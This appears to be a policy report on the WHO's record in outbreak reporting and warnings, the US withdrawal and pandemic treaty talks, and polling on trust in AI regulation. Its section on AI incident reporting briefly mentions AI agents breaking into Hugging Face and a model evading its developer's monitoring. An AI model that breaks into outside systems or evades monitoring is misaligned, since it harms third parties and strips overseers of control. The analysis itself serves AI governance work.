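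The WHO checked governments' claims that smallpox was gone. It sent independent commissions to countries that had reported no cases for two years, and it offered a cash reward to anyone who reported a genuine case.

Trust between the superpowers explains little of this success. Both wanted to stop travellers from bringing smallpox back from abroad, and the campaign did not require either to reveal or give up anything it valued. Rivals can evidently cooperate against a shared danger while hiding their own contribution to it. During the campaign, the Soviet Union was secretly turning smallpox into a weapon. In 1971 an outbreak that probably came from a weapons test killed three people in the Soviet city of Aralsk, and the government never told the WHO.

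SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, showed what the WHO could do when a government withheld information. People in southern China began falling ill in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until the following February. The WHO's head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister, then went well beyond her legal powers. In March 2003 the WHO issued a worldwide alert. It also advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong, and publicly questioned China's figures. On 20 April China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official case count jumped from 37 to more than 300. That same week the WHO also drew protests from a rich democracy, Canada, by warning travellers away from Toronto.

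Pressure on China also came from Jiang Yanyong, a military doctor who had told journalists about patients Beijing's army hospitals had left out of the count. And SARS was easier to stop than COVID-19, since people seldom passed it on before they were visibly ill. But the outbreak ended in July after 774 deaths, and governments were impressed enough to write part of Brundtland's improvisation into the 2005 Regulations, which let the WHO act on unofficial reports.

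### The warnings of 2009 and 2014

The WHO declared its first emergency under the new Regulations in April 2009, for the influenza pandemic, and governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses of vaccine. The disease was mild for most people, and critics accused the agency of creating a panic that enriched drug companies. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that some scientists behind a 2004 WHO guideline on stockpiling influenza drugs had taken money from the manufacturers. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, supposedly to shield them from lobbying.

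In 2011, an official review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. It criticised the secrecy, which had made the charge impossible to refute at the time. The pandemic was not trivial either, since researchers later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, compared with about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths.

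Five years later the WHO made the opposite mistake. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. The WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials worried in June that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

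In 2015, a review panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, found "significant and unjustifiable delays". Criticism over the influenza pandemic may have made the WHO more hesitant, but the agency had also cut its emergency staff after the 2008 financial crisis, and its senior officials were reluctant to challenge member governments. The panel also found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other restrictions that the WHO had not recommended, so the officials' fear for West African economies was reasonable.

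The WHO moved faster in 2026. On 17 May its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over a rare type of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that he had consulted both governments first. Three days later he told reporters that this was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee (WHO, 2026). But the WHO could not issue a warning until it had information about the outbreak, and Health Policy Watch's *DRC Ebola Outbreak May Be Much Larger Than Currently Reported* cites a four-week delay in detecting the disease.

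### COVID-19 and the information from China

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's staff in China saw a public notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan and asked the government about it. For the next three weeks they depended heavily on Chinese officials, who were slow to share information. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before a scientist in Shanghai published the sequence on 11 January without official permission. On 14 January the WHO repeated a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus passed between people, and on 20 January China confirmed that it did.

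Tedros's expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and he waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. He had just returned from Beijing, where he praised China's openness. But recordings later obtained by the Associated Press showed his staff complaining privately that China was telling them too little. He needed China's permission to send experts, and he could have lost it by criticizing China publicly. An international team entered China in February, but the praise made the WHO look partial, especially to an American government that already saw China as a rival.

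An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, reported in May 2021. It thought the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did. It was much harsher about what followed, calling February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited instead of preparing. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Governments have granted neither power in that form.

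The American charge against the WHO is therefore partly right. The agency passed on false reassurance and was too polite about a government that was withholding facts. But the official review does not support the stronger charge that the agency concealed what it knew. An earlier declaration would have saved lives only in countries that acted on it.

### What the public thinks of the WHO

The WHO's reputation outside the United States held up well in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In summer 2020, Pew Research Center found that 64% of people in the UK thought the WHO had handled the outbreak well, while 46% thought their own country had. In Spain, the figures were two-thirds and 54%.

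American opinion of the WHO divided by party almost at once. In spring 2020, shortly after President Trump had suspended payments to the WHO, 62% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Pew Research Center (2020) that it was doing a good job. The BBC's *Which countries does US think handled it best?* reported that about 80% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the WHO's information about the virus. Richard Wike of Pew told the BBC that most Americans had probably not been thinking about the WHO a few weeks earlier, so many must have formed their first opinion of it during Trump's dispute with it.

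Pew Research Center's *4 facts about Americans' views of the World Health Organization* (2025) reports that the share of Americans who think their country benefits from WHO membership fell from 65% in February 2021 to 58% in April 2024. The gap between the parties narrowed from 50 points to 41 over the same period, but only 38% of Republicans saw a benefit in 2024.

Support for the WHO was higher when people were asked a different question. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in *Bipartisan Majorities Oppose US Disengaging from UN Agencies*, gave people arguments for and against taking part in UN bodies. Afterwards, 91% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans favoured taking part in the WHO, according to the Better World Campaign, a group that lobbies for the UN. Some Republicans evidently doubt that the country gains much from membership but still prefer not to leave.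 Others may have changed their minds after hearing the arguments, which voters seldom hear side by side.

Trust in a health agency can also collapse when its leaders change. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, has answered to appointees of President Trump since 2025. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted its health recommendations fell from 92% to 34%, while trust among Republicans rose from 63% to 67%, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year*. Partisanship can therefore reduce trust in a national agency as quickly as in an international one.

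### The withdrawals and their cost

In July 2020, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO. Withdrawal required a year's notice, and President Biden cancelled it when he took office in January 2021. Trump restarted the withdrawal on the first day of his second term, and the country left on 22 January 2026. In their *Joint Statement*, Secretary of State Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy accused the WHO of obstructing information that could have saved American lives and then hiding its failures. In a reply reproduced in Nation Dates NZ's *WHO 2026* (2026), the WHO conceded that nobody had got everything right but stood by its response to the pandemic.

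The WHO and the United States disagree on whether the country has left. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after giving a year's notice and paying what it owed. It has not paid $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to Ratopati's *WHO Executive Board Sidesteps US Declaration to Withdraw from Organization*. The WHO therefore does not recognise the exit, and in May 2026 its governing body, the World Health Assembly, moved to suspend American voting rights by 2027.

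Argentina followed the American example and gave notice in March 2025, complaining that politics rather than science determined the WHO's advice. *Argentina finalises withdrawal from World Health Organization after one-year process* (Buenos Aires Times) reports that it remained in the Pan American Health Organization. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, and Argentina had made no reservation like the American one. The Assembly noted its letter and decided to take no further action. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) compares this outcome with the treatment of the Soviet-bloc countries, which could resume their places years later without applying to rejoin.

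Losing American money has damaged the WHO more than losing a member. The US health department's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* puts recent payments at about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. Washington could therefore have stopped paying the voluntary share, some 84% of the total, without leaving. The WHO cut its core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and 2,507 staff had gone by 13 March 2026. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) adds that the fund for the first days of an outbreak had fallen below $20 million, a fifth of its target, just as Ebola returned.

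The United States was not the sole cause. A WHO memo quoted in Fidelity's *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth* also blamed countries that had reduced foreign aid to pay for defence. But in May 2025 the remaining members approved a second 20% increase in their dues, which they would hardly have done if they had lost faith in the organisation. China now pays the most in dues but still gives little voluntarily, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026)

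The Trump administration also rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025, saying they would let the WHO influence American decisions on matters such as lockdowns and travel. Under the amendments, the WHO can still only recommend lockdowns or travel restrictions, not order them. The amendments created the new pandemic emergency level, required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations, and committed members to fairer access to medical products.

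### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States did not take part. The text states that the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Under its most ambitious provision, participating manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests to the WHO and reserve another 10% for it at cost.

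None of this applies yet, because governments left the hardest part to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and they cannot begin to ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline and that the Assembly gave them another year.

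African countries and the Group for Equity alliance want samples and genetic data to stay under national or regional control. Before seeing the data, a manufacturer would have to sign a binding contract to share vaccines and other products. Both also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license others to make the products. The European Union prefers open databases and several ways for companies to take part. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, blames ideology for the deadlock, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026).

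When the ninth round opened on 2 November 2026, Algeria, speaking for the African group, said that a system with guaranteed access but optional benefits "will not earn the trust of those who provide the materials". Pakistan argued that countries will share quickly if they can trace what companies do with their data and see what they receive in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports both speeches. The round ended without an agreement. Members now aim to finish by the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

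The United States is outside the negotiations but opposes parts of the same programme. It blocked a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness over pathogen sharing, drug patents and what the head of the CDC called "divisive ideologies", as World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) reports. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in October anyway.

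### Distrust, money and sovereignty

One way to isolate the role of distrust in these disputes is to ask what would remain of each if the parties trusted each other completely.

| Dispute | What distrust adds | What would remain without it |
|---|---|---|
| American withdrawal | The belief that the WHO protected China | The size of the American contribution |
| American rejection of the amended Regulations | The fear that advice will turn into orders | A preference for purely national decisions |
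| Contracts before access to pathogen data | The expectation that companies will take the data and keep the vaccines | How many doses companies must share, and at what price |
| Licences for pandemic products | Very little | Who profits from a patent |

Distrust of the WHO was not enough to make other countries leave. Australia doubted the early account of COVID-19 so strongly that it called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and China retaliated against its exports, but Australia stayed in the WHO. The United States differed in having a president who also objected to the cost and to international bodies in general. In his January 2025 order, Trump complained that China paid far less than the United States despite its larger population. Schaefer's *Should the U.S. Rejoin the World Health Organization?* makes a similar conservative case, calling the WHO a mismanaged "money pit" that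 resists reform. These objections would have applied even if the WHO had handled 2020 perfectly, although leaving would have been harder.

In the negotiations over the annex, distrust comes largely from experience. Many poorer countries shared samples quickly during COVID-19 and then waited longest for vaccines. Indonesia had raised the same complaint in 2007, when it stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu to the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments settled that dispute in 2011 with a contract under which manufacturers that use the WHO's influenza network pay towards its costs and promise products or other help in a pandemic. Because the contract obliges companies to help, Indonesia did not have to start trusting them. A similar bargain covering every dangerous pathogen would be worth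 far more money, which is a large part of why governments cannot agree on it.

### Who would report an AI incident

Governments have reasons to keep quiet about an outbreak even though they usually did not cause it. An AI developer has a further reason to keep quiet about a dangerous malfunction, because reporting it often means admitting its own mistake. Some incidents have an outside victim who can report them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But if a model evades its developer's monitoring and does no visible damage, only the company's staff may ever know.

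International reporting would add another obstacle. In both the SARS outbreak of 2002 and the Covid-19 outbreak of 2019, local Chinese officials kept information from the public and from Beijing before Beijing kept any from the WHO. Engineers would have to report an AI incident to company directors, the company to its government, and the government to an international agency. A government that regarded a leading model as a military asset might withhold the report. If engineers, companies and governments each passed on 70% of the serious incidents they knew about, the agency would learn of about a third.

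An AI agency would therefore need the freedom the WHO gained after SARS to use other sources, such as whistleblowers, security researchers, cloud providers and victims. An AI regime could also adapt the four questions in the Regulations. A developer might have to report within a day if two of the following were true: the incident caused serious harm, the model behaved in a way its developer had not expected, the effects could spread beyond the company's own systems, and other companies' models were likely to have the same fault. Questions like these would cover dangers nobody had thought to list.

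The agency would also have to avoid repeating what happened to South Africa. If a company reported a fault and had to suspend its model while competitors kept selling similar ones, the next company to find a fault would say nothing. Regulators could respond by testing every comparable model at once, so that the company that reported first did not suffer alone. They could also copy the bargain on influenza by giving those who supply incident data the first access to any fix.

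### Who would believe the warning

A body that issues warnings can lose credibility through false alarms or missed disasters. Suppose an AI agency examines 20 serious incidents over ten years, two of which will lead to disasters that governments can prevent if they act promptly. With a low threshold for warning, the agency warns about both but also raises ten false alarms, while with a high threshold it warns about one and raises one false alarm. If 80% of governments act on warnings under the high threshold but only 30% do under the low one, the average country acts in time on 0.8 disasters under the high threshold and 0.6 under the low one. The low threshold does better only if more than 40% of governments still act on its warnings.

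Several levels of warning would ease this problem, because the agency could express concern without declaring an emergency. The Stocking panel recommended an intermediate level for the WHO. An AI agency should also publish the names and financial interests of its advisers when it issues a warning, not a year later. Many of the best-qualified people will have worked for an AI company or own shares in one, so critics will make the same accusation that the WHO faced in 2009.

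Even an honest warning would need to come from more than one source. In Verasight's *Americans can't agree on which public-health source to trust most*, a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, 18% said they most trusted international organisations such as the WHO for public health information. That was more than named any other single source, but 22% trusted none of the sources. An AI warning from an international agency alone would miss most of that audience, and one from a national government could lose half of it after an election.

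Governments with the most advanced AI industries would be the hardest to persuade. Washington might dismiss a warning about an American model as an attempt to slow the United States down, and Beijing could do the same with a warning about a Chinese one. The agency could prepare for this by having American and Chinese scientists examine incident evidence together before any emergency, as the smallpox campaign brought Soviet and American doctors together. Both governments would have to let the scientists see the same evidence, but the scientists would not need to trust each other's governments.

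## What polls show about AI regulation and who is trusted with it

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but most doubt that it can do so effectively. In many other countries, people have more confidence in their own governments. Answers vary considerably with how the question is worded, and people in authoritarian states may not say what they think.

### Demand for regulation in the United States

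The main American polls of 2026 show that people want stricter rules on AI. In spring, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought the government had done too little to regulate it, according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre questioned largely the same people again in summer, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records no significant change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reports that the share who thought the government was not doing enough rose five points in a year.

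Three more polls followed in autumn, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, asked about a specific rule. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of the same respondents put safety before innovation. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people wanted more regulation or less.

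| Poll | When and whom | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March, 1,330 citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, too much 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | The same | Too little 68%, too much 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | No 74%, yes 13% |
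| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Yes 86%, no 9% |
| Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8% |
| Navigator Research | Early October, national sample | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |

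Someone can think that AI is developing too quickly without wanting a law to slow it down. People who say the government has done too little are also partly complaining about the current administration. The 86% support for safety standards is more specific evidence, because the question mentioned both a rule and a possible downside. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

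Many people who like AI also want more regulation. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent AI users did. In Annenberg's spring poll, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country thought the government had done too little.

### Doubts about the government

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of them had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

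Many people must therefore both want more regulation and doubt the government. If 65% of the public think the government has done too little and 67% doubt its ability, the two groups add up to 132%, so at least 32% of the public belong to both. Among Democrats the shares are 77% and 74%, so the overlap is at least 51%. Among Republicans they are 53% and 61%, so it is at least 14%. These minimums combine two separate samples and ignore sampling error, but the true overlaps are probably larger.

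These views are compatible. A person who lacks confidence in the government may think that its officials don't understand AI, that they are too close to the companies, or that the president does not want to regulate. Someone who thinks the president is unwilling will also say that the government has done too little. Pew's question does not separate these reasons, although they call for different remedies. Hiring more engineers might reassure people who doubt the government's expertise but not those who doubt its intentions.

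### How the parties changed places

Pew had asked the same questions in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. By February 2026, under President Trump, Democrats had replaced Republicans as the party more sceptical of the government's ability to regulate AI.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
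| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The national figure for the government rose by only five points because confidence rose among Republicans but fell among Democrats. In data Bell compiled for Pew, general trust in the federal government moved in the same directions within each party when the presidency changed hands.

The change may partly reflect policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, so Democrats who wanted rules had good reason to lose confidence. But this cannot easily explain why Republicans became more confident, since most of them also think the government has done too little. Loyalty to the president explains their shift better. The parties had already changed places by March 2025, two months after the inauguration. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found, using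 a differently worded question, that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

Other countries show a similar pattern. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that in most of 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. Such trust therefore depends largely on what people think of whoever holds office, and American opinion will probably shift again when a Democrat becomes president. But 61% of Republicans lacked confidence even with their own president in power, so party loyalty has limits.

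Confidence in companies has also become partisan, with a 12-point gap between the parties, up from almost none in 2024. Democrats may now associate AI executives with the Trump administration, but Pew did not ask people for their reasons.

Democrats and Republicans disagree less about whether to regulate AI than about whom to trust with it. In Annenberg's summer poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. A spring Annenberg poll asked whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democratic candidate, would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any issue. Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to think Harris would have done better, a large gap but the smallest in the survey.

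### Whom Americans would trust instead

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in February and March, reported by The Washington Times (2026), also found that voters did not trust either party to deal with the problems AI would cause. Company leaders fare worse, with 74% of Americans having little or no trust in them in September.

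Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI. Of those asked, 48% chose independent experts from outside both government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies got 21%, as did an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations. Another 17% trusted none of the bodies on the list.

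The popularity of independent experts is hard to interpret because each respondent can imagine experts they would agree with. A real panel would have named members, some of whom had worked in the industry, and would make decisions that people disliked. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI come close to what people say they want, but they have no legal powers.

In September, 86% of people polled supported something close to a law requiring companies to meet safety standards and have independent experts check that they do. Two days after the pollsters finished their interviews, Trump announced an agreement with technology executives that included outside safety assessments. But the measures are voluntary, and the administration proposed no new federal rules.

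### Trust in other countries

Americans are unusually distrustful of their government's ability to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. On average, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest share at 31%, just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%), while Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%) had the highest.

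Pew's survey of 25 countries, also from early 2025, found a similar overall level of trust. In the median country, 55% of people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust was lowest in Greece, at 22%. For some countries, however, Pew's results differ greatly from Ipsos's.

| Country | Trust the government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | Trust the country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) |
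|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 44% |
| Germany | 49% | About two-thirds or more |
| India | 65% | 89% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% |

Part of the difference may arise because one survey asked about the government and the other asked about the country. A German who disliked the ministers in office could still trust the courts and the civil service. The two organisations also recruited people differently. Indonesia ranked near the top and the United States below average in both surveys, but small differences in rank between countries mean little.

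According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%), but only 13% of Americans and 7% of people in Japan trusted China. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, however, more people trusted China than distrusted it.

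Few respondents probably knew much about Chinese or European AI law, and most seem to have relied on their general opinion of the country or bloc. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied with ideology. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of people on the left. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU, compared with 78% of other people.

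An international agreement that looked like an American or Chinese project would therefore start with little public trust in most of these countries. The EU would be a more popular sponsor, but most leading AI developers are based outside it.

### Answers from authoritarian states

China was not among the countries in Pew's survey, and Stanford HAI gives no Chinese figure for trust in the government to regulate AI. Chinese respondents were among the most excited about AI in the Ipsos survey, but that doesn't show that they trust their government to regulate it. If a poll did find that nearly all Chinese people trusted their government with AI, some respondents might have been afraid to say otherwise.

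Researchers use list experiments to measure opinions that people may conceal. They show one group several harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, not which ones. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one expressing support for the Communist Party, and nobody has to reveal their own answer to it. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one.

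Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick applied this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) that direct questions exaggerated support for the Chinese government by about 25 percentage points.

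List experiments are imprecise because some people miscount or answer carelessly. Neither study asked about AI, and people may feel freer to criticise a technology regulator than the party. But if direct questions exaggerated trust in AI regulation by the same 25 points, a Chinese figure of 85% would really be 60%, about the level Ipsos found in Poland and Argentina.

Singapore's 81% is a milder case. One party has governed since 1959 and restricts the press, but the civil service is widely regarded as competent, and a poll can't show how much each contributes to the figure. Limits on democracy do not always produce high trust. In Hungary, only a third of people told Ipsos they trusted the government to regulate AI, although Viktor Orbán had governed for 15 years and his allies controlled much of the press.

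### AI experts and local officials

Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public, but the two groups have similar views on regulation. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts, selected because they had written for or presented at AI conferences. As Stanford HAI reports, 73% of them expected AI to improve how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. In Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of the experts and 58% of the public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the experts, 53% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, so ignorance of the technology cannot fully explain the public's doubts.

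The best evidence on American policymakers is older and covers only local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

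Republican officials became more supportive of AI regulation while a Democrat was president, so trust in their own party's leader cannot explain the change. A sudden advance in AI is a more likely cause, although Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other events of that year. The officials' support also varied by proposal, with 72% across the two surveys favouring rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but 58% opposing a universal basic income as a response to AI.

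30% of respondents felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Most also thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. Members of Congress, senior regulators and company directors have far more influence over frontier AI, and their opinions may be quite different.

### How firm the support is

Regulation of AI is popular but not yet a high priority for most voters. In October, Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Of those polled, 21% chose AI, about the same as for crime and taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. AI's share was up from 7% in December 2025.

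People rate AI as much more important when asked about it alone. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents can call a single issue important without weighing it against others, but choosing five from a list means leaving some out. The lower figure, which comes from that kind of choice, is therefore a better guide to how much a politician would gain by taking up AI safety or lose by ignoring it.

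Mentioning a competing goal also reduces support for regulation. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which of two risks worried them more. Of these, 43% chose limited regulation of AI companies, 33% chose the risk that strict rules might let a country such as China take the lead, and 23% were unsure. Regulation still leads, but by a far smaller margin than 86% to 9%.

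Two other surveys in Stanford HAI's report show how much answers depend on the alternatives offered. In a 2025 academic survey of all 50 states, 41% of respondents said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, Americans preferred advancing science and medicine through AI to protecting industries through regulation, by 53% to 44%. The second question is a poor measure of support for safety rules, because it associates regulation with protecting businesses and innovation with curing disease.

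Some pollsters want a particular answer. Demand Progress, a campaign group, asked 2,000 adults in its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) whether AI could be dangerous, giving weapons development and blackmail as examples. Its next question was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76% said yes. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative the institute offered. Earlier that year, the institute's *New Polling* presented another of its surveys alongside a call for AI legislation. Navigator publishes advice on political messaging as well as polls.

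Sponsorship cannot explain the overall result, though, because Navigator's 66% is close to what the Annenberg researchers found, and Demand Progress got a lower figure than Quinnipiac did for a similar idea. Polls from groups with a stake are more useful for seeing which arguments appeal to people than for estimating exactly how many support a law.

The largest unknown is how much the public would give up for safety. Gallup found in 2025, as Quinnipiac did a year later, that Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed. But slower development is vague, and many people would welcome it. Staying ahead of China is a more serious competing goal, and it mattered to 69% of Quinnipiac's September respondents. At least 55% must therefore have supported safety standards and also wanted to stay ahead, but the pollsters did not ask which they would give up.

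The dispute over data centres suggests that personal costs can change opinion quickly. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in Annenberg's polls, while demand for regulation hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as a reason. People who object to AI because it raises their bills might also object to a safety rule that did so. Europeans' views on climate are another reason for caution, because far more people believed in the danger than supported fuel taxes. To find out how much of the 86% would remain, pollsters would have to ask about a specific rule with a stated price or waiting time.

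## Whether trust predicts support for AI rules

Many Americans want stricter AI rules and also doubt that their government can regulate AI well. This doesn't show whether people who trust the government are more likely to support the rules. Two studies of this question seem to disagree. One found more support among people who trusted governments, while the other, with a sample thirteen times as large, found no link.

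Before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans about 13 AI problems that companies and governments might have to manage. Americans considered all 13 important but had only low to moderate trust in the institutions that would deal with them. GovAI's 2025 review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, describes much the same combination. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, asked whether people want to restrict or ban AI for economic or moral reasons. Ehret did not study trust, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, cite the work as evidence that opinions on AI rules depend on the consequences people expect from AI.

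### Two studies with different answers

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured support for slowing AI with statements about public campaigns and government regulation that would slow its development. For bans, they used statements about AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines.

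The table shows standardised coefficients. Each is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor, holding the model's other predictors constant.

| Predictor | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with risk included | Bans | Bans, with risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | no clear link |
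| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk from AI | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

A coefficient of 0.23 is modest. It means people who scored about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point measure of trust in government scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point measure of support for slowing AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". The average was 5.3, and every country's average was above the midpoint. After adjusting for country, age, education, opinions of AI and other differences, people with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, so the true difference could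 be zero and is unlikely to be large. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity.

### What counted as trust in government

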